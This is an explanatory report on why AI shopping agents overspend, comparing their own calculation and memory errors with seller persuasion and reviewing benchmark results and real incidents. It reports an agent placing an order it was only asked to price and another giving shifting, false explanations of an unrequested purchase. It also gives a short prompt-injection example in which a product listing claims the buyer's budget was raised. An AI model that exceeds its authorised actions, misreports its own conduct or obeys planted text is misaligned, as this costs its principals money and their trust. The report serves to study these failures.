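# Why AI shopping agents overspend: competence errors and persuasion by sellers

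## What counts as overspending and what can cause it

An AI shopping agent is a program that buys things for a person or firm, called its principal. It combines a large language model, which reads and writes text, with software that lets the model search the web, fill a basket, message sellers and pay. A seller can also use a language model to handle its side of the deal, in which case a buyer agent bargains with a seller agent.

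AI shopping agents sometimes spend more than the people they shop for allowed. Some add up a basket wrongly or lose track of an earlier order, without any pressure from a seller. Others are persuaded by a seller to spend more. Both causes can produce the same charge, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one was responsible.

### From a request to a payment

A full purchase involves searching, choosing, sometimes negotiating, and paying. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, is designed for agents that do all of these. Its newer version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has the shopping agent find products, build the checkout and execute the purchase. So far, however, Visa's chief executive sees consumers adopting AI for shopping ahead of payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).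 An agent that only recommends cannot overspend by itself, but an over-budget recommendation costs just as much if the principal approves it without checking.

The agent is usually told its budget in words. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had buyer and seller agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate. They wrote the budget into the buyer's standing instructions as a dollar figure and told the agent to reject any deal above it. A consumer would state the budget less formally. One of the example requests in the first version of AP2 is for two concert tickets, with the condition "don't spend more than $1000".

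A limit of this sort is just text in the model's input, and it holds only if the model applies it. The newer AP2 also lets the user sign constraints that ordinary software must check before a payment goes through, so a spending limit set this way is a hard cap enforced outside the model.

### Breaking the budget and paying too much

An agent violates its budget when it offers or pays more than the limit its principal set. It overpays when it pays more than the lowest price at which it could have bought the same goods. An agent can overpay and still stay within budget. It can also exceed the budget without overpaying, if even the lowest available price is above the limit.

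Suppose a small office gives its agent $100, delivery included, to buy three desk lamps and two power strips. The lamps cost $18.50 each, the strips $14.25 each, and delivery is $9:

3 × $18.50 + 2 × $14.25 + $9 = $93

The agent is $7 under its limit. If another shop sells the same lamps for $16.50 with the same delivery charge, the agent has overpaid by $6 without violating any constraint. If the cheapest such basket anywhere costs $105, an agent that buys it exceeds its budget but does not overpay.

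Zhu and colleagues measured the two separately. Their overpayment rate is narrower than the definition here, since it counts only deals that closed above the listed retail price. They also describe "early settlement", in which buyers with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's price once it fell under their budget, while buyers with tighter budgets kept bargaining. All of those early deals would pass a budget check. Overpayment can also happen without a seller in the conversation. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), models choosing among listings sometimes missed one that was 1% cheaper, or dismissed its lower price as a display error.

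Many shopping failures involve no overspending. In November the card network Visa (2026) published a test of 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, in which the models passed 57.2% of runs. Of the failed runs, 46% ended with no purchase. In the rest, the agent bought something that didn't meet the customer's requirements, or bought before it had found out what they all were. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) also describes agents that bought the wrong product or failed to suggest a suitable one. In the television task, the requirements the agent had to find out from the customer included a budget, but Visa's announcement doesn't separately count purchases that exceeded it, so the failure rate of about 43% doesn't measure how often agents overspend.

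### Mistakes that need no seller

A competence error is a mistake in calculation, counting, price or memory that an agent can make without pressure from anyone. An agent filling the office's basket can make any of these mistakes.

An agent can overspend because of an arithmetic slip. For example, it might add $84 of goods to $9 of delivery, drop the carried ten and get $83. That seems to leave room for a $12 pack of bulbs, so it adds the bulbs and calculates a new total of $95, but the shop charges $105. A calculator prevents this error if the agent uses it. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that calculation errors rose in one model as it called its calculator less often.

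With a miscounted basket, the agent adds up the prices correctly but orders the wrong quantity. For example, it might press the button again after a slow page load and order four lamps instead of three. It correctly calculates a total of $93 for three lamps, but the shop charges $111.50 for four.

A hallucinated price is one the model produces without support from anything it has read. The agent records the power strips at $14.25 when their page lists them at $19.25, so the true total is $103. *Sentry* (2026) presents a method for helping agents recover from their own failures. Its guidance for a shopping agent covers hallucination and includes a warning against inferring a product's size or colour from its title. Real pages are also easy to misread. In *AgenticShop*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran agents on live shopping sites and found that promotional content often distracted them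 and left them with incorrect product information. If the page is accurate and the agent picks up the wrong number, that is still a competence error.

Lost state means the agent has forgotten something it needs to carry from one step to the next, such as how much it has already spent. Suppose the agent bought the $12 bulbs yesterday out of the same $100. If it has no record of that order today and spends $93, the office has paid $105. The agent can also forget the limit itself. Under the heading "objective drift", *Sentry* tells the agent to keep the original constraints as hard filters and to reject a product that exceeds the price limit even when it fits the category.

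Errors do not always fit these four categories. *Sentry* also covers agents that choose one product in their reasoning but click on another. If the other product costs more, the total rises even though the agent calculated, counted, read and remembered correctly. This is still a competence error in the broad sense, because it can happen without any action by a seller.

### What a seller can do

Persuasion means words from a seller that change what the agent accepts while prices and facts stay the same. The seller may offer reasons, appeal to emotion, press for a quick decision or repeat a refusal to go lower. For example, the seller proposes a $15 warranty on the lamps, stresses how awkward it would be if one failed, and truthfully says the offer ends tonight. The agent accepts and pays $108, which is over its limit, even though it had the correct price and limit and added up the total correctly.

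Deception causes overspending by giving the agent false information. For example, the seller's page lists the power strips at $14.25, but the checkout charges $19.25, which brings the total to $103. A fake review that steers the agent to a more expensive lamp is also deception. The agent may reason correctly from what it has read and still overspend.

Prompt injection is outside text that the agent obeys as if its principal had written it. For example, a product description might include a line stating that the office has raised its limit to $110 and wants the warranty included, and the agent then pays $108. Unlike persuasion, which gives the agent reasons to depart from the principal's instruction, an injection replaces that instruction.

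The line between persuasion and injection is not sharp. "Your manager would surely approve another eight dollars" is persuasion if the agent weighs it as an argument, but close to injection if the agent treats it as the approval itself. Sellers can also bring on competence errors. A series of bundle offers and revised discounts gives the agent more arithmetic to get wrong. If it then miscalculates the total, the error is its own, although the seller created the conditions for it.

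### Unclear budgets and undisclosed fees

An ambiguous budget can lead even a competent agent to overspend without any manipulation by the seller. Li and colleagues word their budgets as a cap, as "around" some amount or as a range, and judge all of them on the final amount due, including delivery. A real principal may specify neither the type of limit nor whether it includes delivery. If the office had written only "$100 for supplies", the agent could reasonably have read that as the cost of the goods. Adding the bulbs would then bring the goods to $96, and delivery would bring the bill to $105. Whether that is a violation depends on what the office meant.

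Prices can also change between the search and the checkout. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about 70% of the agents' price failures came from products over the user's budget. The researchers suggest two possible reasons, of which only the second is clearly a competence error. The first is that web prices fluctuate across product variants and purchase options. The second is that agents struggle to combine base price, shipping, taxes and discounts when a user asks for something "under $50 including shipping".

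Undisclosed fees can also cause overspending, as when an $8 handling charge that first appears on the final bill raises the total from $93 to $101. UK guidance requires businesses to ensure that AI agents used in marketing give accurate prices that include all unavoidable charges, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). The buyer's bill is $101 whether the seller hid the fee to deceive them or left it out of the price feed by mistake.

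### Why the receipt does not settle it

| What happened | Total by the agent's own reckoning | What the office paid |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as planned | $93 | $93 |
| Agent drops a ten and adds the bulbs | $95 | $105 |
| Agent orders a fourth lamp by mistake | $93 | $111.50 |
| Agent records $14.25 for strips that cost $19.25 | $93 | $103 |
| Agent forgets yesterday's $12 order | $93 | $105, over two orders |
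| Seller talks the agent into a $15 warranty | $108 | $108 |

The card company sees only the total in the last column and perhaps the items, so it often can't tell what caused the overspending. The $105 receipt for three lamps, two strips, a pack of bulbs and delivery could mean that the agent dropped a ten when adding, that a seller talked it into the bulbs, or that it took the $100 limit to exclude delivery. A fourth lamp may be a miscount or the result of a sales pitch for a spare. The $103 total could equally come from a price the agent invented or one the seller misstated. Even a warranty is weak evidence that a seller persuaded the agent, since an agent could choose one unprompted and then add up wrongly. The forgotten order is even harder to detect, because it leaves two receipts, for $12 and $93, and neither exceeds the limit.

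If the agent's running total was logged, comparing it with the charge narrows down the possible causes. In the warranty case the two match, so the agent had the correct figure when it overspent. In the other four cases they differ, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the agent invented a price or the page displayed a false one. To find out, an investigator needs a copy of the page as the agent saw it.

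A table of likely disputes in the first version of AP2 includes the case of an agent that buys something over budget without the user's approval of the final cart. As evidence, it proposes comparing the user's signed instruction with the transaction. These payment records can show that the total exceeded the limit, but not whether the agent miscounted or a seller persuaded it to spend more.

### Opportunity and the infeasible deal

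An agent can break its budget only if it gets the chance. Opportunity is how often it faces an offer above its budget, and a raw violation rate mixes this with how the agent behaves once the offer arrives:

violation rate = share of cases with an over-budget offer × share of those cases in which the agent accepts

Suppose two agents each conduct 100 negotiations. The first receives an over-budget offer in 5 of them and accepts once, for a violation rate of 1%. The second receives such offers in 50 and accepts 5 times, for a rate of 5%. The second agent's violation rate is five times higher, but it accepted in 10% of the negotiations where it received an over-budget offer, compared with 20% for the first agent.

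Zhu and colleagues gave AI buyers five budget levels, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale price. No model went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price. This is weak evidence of restraint, because these buyers never receive an over-budget offer if the seller asks for the retail price or less.

At the lowest budget level, no acceptable price exists. If a lamp set costs the seller $125 wholesale and the buyer has $100, any price they agree on breaks the buyer's budget, puts the seller below cost, or does both. A negotiation like this, in which the seller's lowest price is above the buyer's budget, is called an infeasible deal, and the right outcome is to walk away. A study with many infeasible deals will tend to record more violations than one with few, even if the agents are identical.

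Competence errors turn into budget violations mainly when the basket is already close to the limit, so a count of violations understates how often agents make mistakes. If the office had needed only $60 of goods and delivery, an unneeded lamp would have brought the bill to $78.50, still within the limit, and nobody would have recorded a violation.

### What follows from the cause

Each cause needs a different fix. A calculator fixes the dropped ten, rechecking the page before payment catches the invented price, and a ledger of past orders catches the forgotten bulbs. None of these helps with the warranty, where every number was right, and training an agent to resist sales talk doesn't improve its addition. A hard cap can block the charge whatever the cause, provided it counts everything the agent has spent. *ActWithin* (2026) notes that AP2 already supports cumulative budgets, which could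 include yesterday's order.

Whether overspending will decline as agents improve also depends on its cause. In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, Kubinec (2026) asked Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, what it would cost to cover agents' errors, and Gebb replied in part that agents will improve over time. That is a reasonable expectation for arithmetic and counting, but a less safe one for persuasion, since sellers can use better models too. Better arithmetic also won't help an agent avoid a fee that the seller never disclosed.

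Who should bear the loss also depends partly on the cause. If a seller's agent misstates a price, the seller is the obvious party to pay. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. If the buyer agent drops a ten in its arithmetic, responsibility seems to lie with whoever built or supplied it. The loss is harder to assign when a seller persuades the agent honestly, because the seller told no lies and the principal forbade the purchase.

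The payment systems do not yet sort losses this way. The newer AP2 leaves the details of dispute resolution out of its scope, and *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which proposes a settlement layer on top of AP2, notes that the protocol does not define reimbursement either. American Express has announced protection for US cardholders whose registered agents make errors. Under the terms in *The next generation of commerce*, eligible errors include purchases that deviate from the intent the cardholder approved. If that intent included a $100 limit, the dropped ten and the warranty would both seem to qualify, and the company would not need to know which had happened. Cover may be unavailable where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and the terms give "best" and "really nice" as examples. A cardholder who asked for supplies at "around $100" could therefore have trouble claiming for a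 bill of $105.

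## Baskets bought with no seller to persuade: ComboShoppingBench

An experiment can separate an agent's own mistakes from a seller's influence by leaving the seller out. In August 2026 Li and colleagues, who work at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, published 291 shopping tasks without a seller. Each task calls for several items that have to work together, such as a phone with accessories that fit it or a meal for a group. The team ran 11 AI models on the tasks, each with reasoning on and with reasoning off. A model with reasoning on works through the problem in text before it acts.

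The agents had three search tools, covering a fixed catalogue of about 4.6 million products, and a calculator that runs short Python programs. The agents and shops could not contact each other, so no seller pressed an agent to accept a basket that was over its limit. The catalogue's product titles and review summaries can contain sales language, but that text never changes in response to what an agent does.

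### From a hidden basket to a budget

Li and colleagues built each task backwards from a solution. They gave a theme, such as setting up a new phone, to an exploration agent that searched the catalogue for a suitable basket. Software then checked that the products existed, came from the right shops and met each shop's minimum order. The checked basket proves that the task can be solved, but the tested agents never see it and don't have to reproduce it. Only 7.2% of the fully successful answers matched it exactly, and 33.1% had no product in common with it.

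Next, a language model wrote five or six coupons for the basket. Some take off a fixed sum, some take off a fixed sum only if the goods reach a minimum price, and some take off a percentage up to a maximum. About 70% of the coupons belong to groups from which the agent may use only one. The coupons include decoys, such as a large percentage discount with a low maximum. Decoys are the closest thing in the test to a sales tactic, but the agent can read their full terms, so an agent that chooses one has failed to compare the numbers.

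Software then calculated the least a shopper could legally pay for the hidden basket. The budget range extends 15% above and below that amount, or 5 yuan for very cheap baskets, and is rounded outwards. If the lowest payment is 298.14 yuan, the budget runs from 250 to 350 yuan. The agent sees only one form of this budget, which is a cap ("should not exceed 350") in 100 tasks, the explicit range in 103, and an approximate price ("around 300") in 88.

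Every budget can therefore be met, with some slack. An agent that chose the hidden basket in this example could make a 50-yuan mistake and still stay under the 350-yuan cap.

### How the code works out the bill

The amount that counts against the budget is the final bill:

amount due = goods at catalogue prices − valid discounts + delivery fees

Each takeaway shop charges its own delivery fee and waives it if the order is large enough. Ordinary online goods have no shipping fee in this test. Fixed discounts come off first, and percentage discounts apply to what is left. Li and colleagues give the example of 150 yuan of goods with two coupons. The first takes 20 yuan off goods totalling more than 120 yuan, leaving 130. The second takes 10% off that, leaving 117, and a 5-yuan delivery fee brings the bill to 122 yuan.

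A tested agent answers with a written recommendation that includes product and coupon codes. A language model extracts the products, quantities and coupons from this text, and ordinary code then looks up the prices and calculates the bill. The budget check uses this bill instead of the agent's own total, so an agent can't pass by reporting a total that is too low. The weak point is the extraction step, because the model records a quantity of one when the answer doesn't mention a quantity. If an agent meant to order four of an item but didn't say so, the calculated bill will be too low.

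### Budget compliance with and without reasoning

For seven of the 11 models, the table shows the share of tasks in which the recalculated bill met the budget and how often the model used the calculator.

| Model | Compliance, reasoning on | Compliance, reasoning off | Calculator calls per task, on | Calculator calls per task, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 87.3% | 82.8% | 1.92 | 7.04 |
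| GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 61.9% | 1.89 | 1.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.5% | 78.4% | 1.61 | 3.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 82.5% | 1.29 | 4.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 1.11 | 3.06 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 72.9% | 53.6% | 0.15 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.2% | 74.6% | 1.19 | 4.21 |

Reasoning raised compliance in eight of the 11 models, most of all in GPT-5.5, which gained 24.4 percentage points. Better coupon use probably explains part of that gain. GPT-5.5 found the cheapest valid coupon combination in 94.2% of tasks with reasoning on and 39.2% with it off, and a worse combination means a higher bill. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage over the other models, because the researchers used it to find the hidden baskets and to write the coupons and requests.

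### Why a failed budget check is often not overspending

When a request gave a range or said "around", the budget check fails baskets that cost too little as well as those that cost too much, so GPT-5.5's score of 61.9% does not mean that it overspent in the other 38.1% of tasks. Across all 22 configurations, 85% of answers complied with a cap and 87% with an explicit range, but only 49% met the budget when the request said "around". Another 36% of the answers to "around" requests cost too little, which leaves about 15% that cost too much.

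From these percentages, an average configuration would fail roughly 73 of the 291 budget checks (25%): 15 with caps, 13 with ranges and 45 with "around" budgets. About 32 of those 45 baskets were too cheap. The average configuration therefore overspent in at most about 42 tasks (14%), counting every failure with a range as overspending.

The lower limit has some basis. Li and colleagues asked 35 people how far a bill could be from a stated amount and still be "about" that amount, and the median answers were 17% below and 13% above. A customer who asks for a 300-yuan set and gets one for 200 may have received worse goods than they wanted, but the agent hasn't overspent.

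The failure rate for caps comes closest to a true overspending rate, because a cap has no lower limit. Even that 15% may be slightly too high, because the extraction step found no basket in 84 of the 6,402 answers across the whole test, and some of those may have counted as failures. The rate also depends on how tightly the researchers set the caps.

### How a basket goes over its cap

Suppose a customer sets a cap of 145 yuan for a group meal and has the two coupons from the earlier example. The agent picks 170 yuan of food from one shop. The first coupon lowers the price to 150 yuan and the second to 135, then delivery raises it to 140, 5 yuan under the cap. With any of three mistakes, the agent could still report 140 yuan while the real bill exceeds the cap.

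| What the agent got wrong | Agent's total | Recalculated bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 yuan | 140 yuan |
| 60 yuan of the food doesn't count towards the first coupon's minimum | 140 yuan | 158 yuan |
| The drinks come from a second shop, which charges 6 yuan for delivery | 140 yuan | 146 yuan |
| The order has two portions of a 30-yuan dish, but the agent priced one | 140 yuan | 167 yuan |

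In the second row, only 110 yuan of food counts towards the 120-yuan minimum, so the 20-yuan discount does not apply. The 10% coupon still applies, and the bill comes to 158 yuan. In the last row, the customer pays for an extra dish, less the 10% discount.

*ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) records OpenAI's GPT-4.1 making the coupon mistake. The model had to find four pet supplements for no more than 2,601 Philippine pesos. The customer had a voucher for 392 pesos off, valid only for goods from a single shop that together cost more than 2,368 pesos. GPT-4.1 chose four products, correctly added their prices to get 2,724.72 pesos, subtracted the voucher and reported a total of 2,332.72.

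One of the four products came from a different shop. The other three cost 2,148 pesos, too little to qualify for the voucher, so the real bill was 2,724.72 pesos, or 123.72 over the budget. GPT-4.1 had already opened the page of a product from the right shop that would have completed the order. Its arithmetic was correct, so a calculator would have produced the same wrong total. *Shopping Companion* (2026) sorts the errors in 69 failed shopping runs into six categories, one of which is combining products from different shops without checking that the voucher allows it.

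Wang and colleagues also scored separately whether agents stayed within budget, with no lower limit on spending. GPT-4.1 stayed within budget in 82.0% of the 250 coupon and budget tasks when it wrote out its reasoning before each action, and in 61.6% when it didn't. Writing out its reasoning made almost no difference for GPT-4o (62.4% against 61.6%). These are older models, but the check measures overspending more directly than the compliance figures from JD.com. Its main flaw is that an agent can lower its total and pass by leaving out one of the products.

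### Fewer calculator calls and more calculation errors

Qwen3.6-27B did worse with reasoning on. Its budget compliance fell from 74.6% to 63.2%, and it found the cheapest coupon combination in 27.1% of tasks, down from 64.3%. All the agents had instructions to use the calculator for sums that are easy to get wrong, such as coupon thresholds and final payments, but with reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B called it 1.19 times per task, down from 4.21. Li and colleagues found that its calculation errors increased. They suggest that the model relied too heavily on its own reasoning where it needed exact computation.

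This explanation is plausible for Qwen3.6-27B, but fewer calculator calls didn't always lead to worse results in the other models. Ten of the 11 models used the calculator less with reasoning on, and seven of those ten stayed within budget more often. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro almost stopped using it, yet its budget compliance rose by 19 points. Some models may do sums reliably in their written reasoning, or put a whole bill into one program instead of making several calls.

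Turning reasoning on can change which products an agent searches for and which coupons it compares, as well as its use of the calculator. A cleaner test would leave reasoning on and vary only whether the agent has to use the calculator.

### The missing breakdown by cause

Li and colleagues report how often the agents chose poor coupons. They also found that agents missed quantity requirements more often than any other kind except compatibility between items. But they don't report how many baskets went over a cap because of a coupon, a fee, a quantity or a wrong price, or how far over those baskets went.

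The recorded answers could fill part of this gap. Each agent had to state the final payment, so a researcher could compare the stated payment with the recalculated bill for every basket over its cap, as in the office example. If the stated payment was also over the cap, the agent had failed to apply the limit. If it was within the cap, the agent had made a mistake in the prices, quantities, fees or discounts.

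A separate accuracy check comes closest to detecting invented prices, by comparing the prices, discounts and totals in each answer with the recalculated bill. GPT-5.5 passed in 90.4% of tasks with reasoning on and 70.8% with it off. An answer also fails if it leaves out a unit price or gets a discount wrong, so the failure rate is a poor measure of how often an agent made up a price.

### Invented prices and extra items

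*Shopping Companion* provides somewhat more direct evidence on hallucinated prices. A language model sorted a sample of 69 failed runs and put eight (11.6%) in a category for agents that made up or misattributed product specifications and prices, with no basis in what the tools had returned. Some of the eight may have involved only specifications, and relying on a model to sort the runs adds some uncertainty to a count this small. The sample also contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents invent prices in general.

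*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) separates hallucinated numbers from hallucinated product attributes in 100 shopping trials for each of eight open-weight models. Two of the models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-30B, invented attributes much more often than the others but did not invent numbers unusually often. An agent that makes up a product's features therefore won't necessarily make up its price, so an overall hallucination score is a poor guide to the risk of overspending.

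In the same trials, Qwen3.5-35B bought too much. It achieved the shopping goal in 66% of trials, more than any other model, but ended with exactly the right cart in only 49%. It found most of the items it was supposed to buy and added others nobody had requested. These trials don't show how many of the carts would have gone over a budget.

### Lost state over long tasks

Each JD.com task is a single order that an agent must complete in at most 16 steps, so the agent has no earlier purchases to remember. Longer tasks better test whether agents keep track of what they know and what they have spent.

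Du, Li and Zhang (2026), in *EComAgentBench*, gave seven models up to 100 tool calls to find one product. They split the customer's requirements among the request, a stored profile and answers the agent could get only by asking. Almost all the models opened the profile but often failed to act on it. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the request and 69.8% of those in the profile. Du and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in using the information, not finding it. Some agents may have forgotten a requirement they had read, while others may have remembered it but failed to find a product that met it.

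A budget applied in 33 of these tasks, and the agent had to check the price against it after subtracting a voucher. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, choosing a fully suitable product in 63.6% of them. Its failures weren't necessarily over budget, since a product with the wrong features also counts as a failure. Each task involved buying only one product, so the agent didn't have to keep a running total.

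In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents using models from early 2025 ran a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages, starting with $500. Some forgot orders, and others tried to stock products that hadn't arrived yet. Gemini 1.5 Pro reported that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance. An agent that underestimates its money like this will probably spend too little. The mistake closest to overspending came in the most successful run, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage.

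A simple lack of memory doesn't seem to have caused the breakdowns. The agents could see roughly the last 30,000 tokens of their history (a token is a short piece of text), and they could keep notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models, the date memory filled up and the date sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries in its notes but never reread them.

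Newer models keep better records. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models each ran a coffee-roasting business for 90 simulated days, with late fees for unpaid invoices. Claude Opus 5.5 kept a ledger of what it owed and when, and GPT-6 Astra wrote a script that paid invoices as they came due. Seven of the eight models made a profit on average, which would be unlikely if they broke down as often as models did in early 2025. But *CoffeeBench* measured net income, which also depends on how well a model bargains, and didn't count forgotten orders or payments.

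Both business simulations include sellers. Suppliers in the vending test answer emails, and the coffee firms negotiate with each other, so the overall scores reflect both forgotten orders and the results of bargaining. This mixing is a greater problem in the newer version of the vending test, which includes adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

### Two orders for eggs

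Outside simulations, agents have also made unwanted purchases without a seller talking to them. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites, by asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and giving it his address. Operator ordered the eggs without asking him. The charge was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Operator* page. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was investigating why the agent occasionally didn't send confirmations.

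Fowler had asked Operator only to compare prices and had not authorised it to spend anything, but it placed an order. He had not set a spending limit, so this wasn't a budget violation in the usual sense. None of the errors in the JD.com tasks quite matches this one, because Operator didn't need to miscalculate or misread a price to make it.

The other case looks more like a wrong quantity. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes an investor, Matt Smith, who received 72 eggs in November 2026 after his agent put four cartons of 18 in the cart. When Smith asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. When he replied that the list had no such line, it said it had added them for no reason. Its explanations are weak evidence of what went wrong, since it dropped the first one as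 soon as he challenged it. Landymore doesn't mention a spending limit here either. The agent said Smith had checked out the cart himself, which would have given him a chance to notice the eggs before paying.

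## Two models bargaining: the consumer-market experiments of 2025

When a seller takes part in the purchase, the seller's persuasion joins the agent's own mistakes as a likely cause of overspending. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues published what they call the first systematic study of fully automated bargaining between AI agents in a realistic consumer setting. Some of their AI buyers agreed to pay more than their instructions allowed, and the study made these budget violations a research topic.

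The nine models tested range from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, to o3 and o4-mini, from April 2025. All of them are now far behind the best models, so the overspending rates measured then are a poor guide to how often a current agent would overspend. The experimental design still matters because later studies reused it.

### How the negotiations ran

Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which makes 81 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over each of 50 products once at each of five budget levels. That comes to 20,250 negotiations, or 2,250 for each buyer model.

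Both agents knew the product's features and retail price. Only the buyer knew its budget, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer opened the negotiation, and the two took turns for up to 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o extracted the current price and judged whether the buyer had accepted the offer, rejected it or wanted to continue. If 30 rounds passed without a decision, the researchers counted the negotiation as a rejection.

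One product in the dataset is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. Its five budgets would be:

| Budget level | How it is set | Budget for the Camry | Prices within both agents' limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail | retail price | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Mid | halfway between wholesale and retail | $24,295.50 | $21,596 to $24,295.50 |
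| Wholesale | wholesale cost | $21,596 | $21,596 only |
| Low | 0.8 × wholesale | $17,276.80 | none |

At the three lower levels, a seller who opens at the retail price is asking for more than the buyer's budget. At the lowest level, no deal is feasible.

### How often the buyers went over budget

The out-of-budget rate is the share of attempted negotiations in which the buyer accepted a price above its budget. No model overspent at the retail or high budget, perhaps only because sellers rarely asked for more than those amounts. All the violations therefore come from the three lower budgets, which account for three-fifths of the negotiations, so multiplying a model's overall rate by 5/3 gives its rate at those budgets.

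| Buyer model | Out-of-budget rate, all budgets | Implied rate, three lower budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 0.6% |

The lowest rates are based on very few cases. GPT-4o-mini's 0.36% corresponds to about eight negotiations out of 2,250, while Qwen2.5-7B's rate corresponds to about 265.

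Zhu and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B both went over budget in more than 10% of all cases, but their table lists only 6.25% for GPT-3.5. They may be referring to the rate at the three lower budgets, which is just above 10% for GPT-3.5. They also published the study in the proceedings of a workshop on legal language processing in November 2025, but that version is only one page long, so the longer paper remains the source for the rates.

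Qwen2.5-7B, the worst model, overspent about as often when there was an acceptable price to bargain for as when there was none, so the infeasible deals don't account for most of the violations, at least for this model. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives its rate as 18.7% at the mid budget and 20.2% at the low one. Given the overall rate, that implies about 20% at the wholesale budget. With only about 450 negotiations at each level, differences this small could be chance.

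The out-of-budget rate also ignores the size of the overrun. For a buyer with the Camry's mid budget of $24,295.50, accepting a round $24,300 counts as a violation, just as paying the full $26,995 does. Most users would hardly mind going over by $4.50 but would be angry about going over by $2,699.50.

### What the judge could get wrong

All of these rates depend on GPT-4o reading the conversations correctly, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how often it made mistakes. Their instructions could have led it to overcount or undercount.

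The price extractor reads only the seller's latest message. Suppose the seller of the Camry has just quoted $25,200, and a buyer with the mid budget offers $24,000. The seller replies "You've got a deal" without naming a figure, and the buyer says thank you. The judge correctly records an acceptance, but the extractor finds no price. The paper doesn't explain what happens then. *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), a later study that reuses the design, carries the previous price forward. Under that rule, the sale would be recorded at $25,200, $904.50 over budget, although the agents agreed on $24,000.

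The judge can also misclassify an offer as an acceptance. Suppose the seller is asking $25,200 and the buyer writes, "I'll take it today if you can do $24,000." If the judge misses the condition, it ends the negotiation and records a sale at $25,200.

Small error rates add up here, because the judge reads every message the buyer sends. If it wrongly sees an acceptance in 0.5% of messages, then over ten messages it will cut short about 5% of negotiations:

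1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Ten is realistic, since the average negotiation in the study by Luca and colleagues lasted 10 to 14 turns, depending on the model. The judge also has more chances to make this mistake when a model bargains for longer.

These errors would show up only at the lower budgets, because at the retail and high budgets a wrongly recorded price would usually still be within the limit. A judge that misread buyers at random could therefore produce the same pattern as buyers who are careless with their limits, with no violations at the top two budget levels and some at the lower ones.

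Other errors would hide real overspending. The extractor is instructed to ignore warranties, insurance and accessories, and one example in its instructions is a car at $15,500 with an optional $1,200 warranty. A buyer with $16,000 that takes both spends $16,700, but the study would record $15,500 and no violation. The judge also has to consider whether the buyer has said it can't afford the price. The buyer is instructed to say this when an offer is over budget, so if it does so as a bargaining move, the judge may close the negotiation as a rejection before the buyer can give in.

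The overall direction of the judge's errors is impossible to determine. They are unlikely to explain the whole gap between Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini, which is more than 250 negotiations, but they could plausibly account for the gap between o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which is only about one point, or some 23 negotiations. Having people read a sample of the accepted deals would have settled much of this. Recording each offer and acceptance in a fixed format would also help. *AgenticPay* (2026), a benchmark with more than 110 negotiation tasks, partly does this through what it calls structured action extraction.

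### Weak arithmetic as an explanation

Zhu and colleagues blame the violations and other costly behaviour on limited numerical reasoning, unstable decisions and imperfect instruction following, but did not test any of these explanations separately.

Numerical reasoning is the easiest of the three to check against the results. The bargaining task needs very little of it, because a buyer only has to compare one price with one budget, whereas the shopping agents in the JD.com tests had to combine quantities, coupon thresholds and delivery fees. Qwen2.5-7B may sometimes have failed at that comparison, especially late in a long conversation. But o3 was built for difficult reasoning, and it is very unlikely to have missed that $25,200 is more than $24,295.50.

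Some evidence suggests that agents overspend because they lack ability. Qwen2.5-14B went over budget less than half as often as Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also combined each model's discounts and profits into a negotiation score, which correlated strongly with scores on standard tests of general knowledge (0.93), mathematics (0.87) and science (0.80). However, the negotiation score doesn't measure whether a model keeps to its budget.

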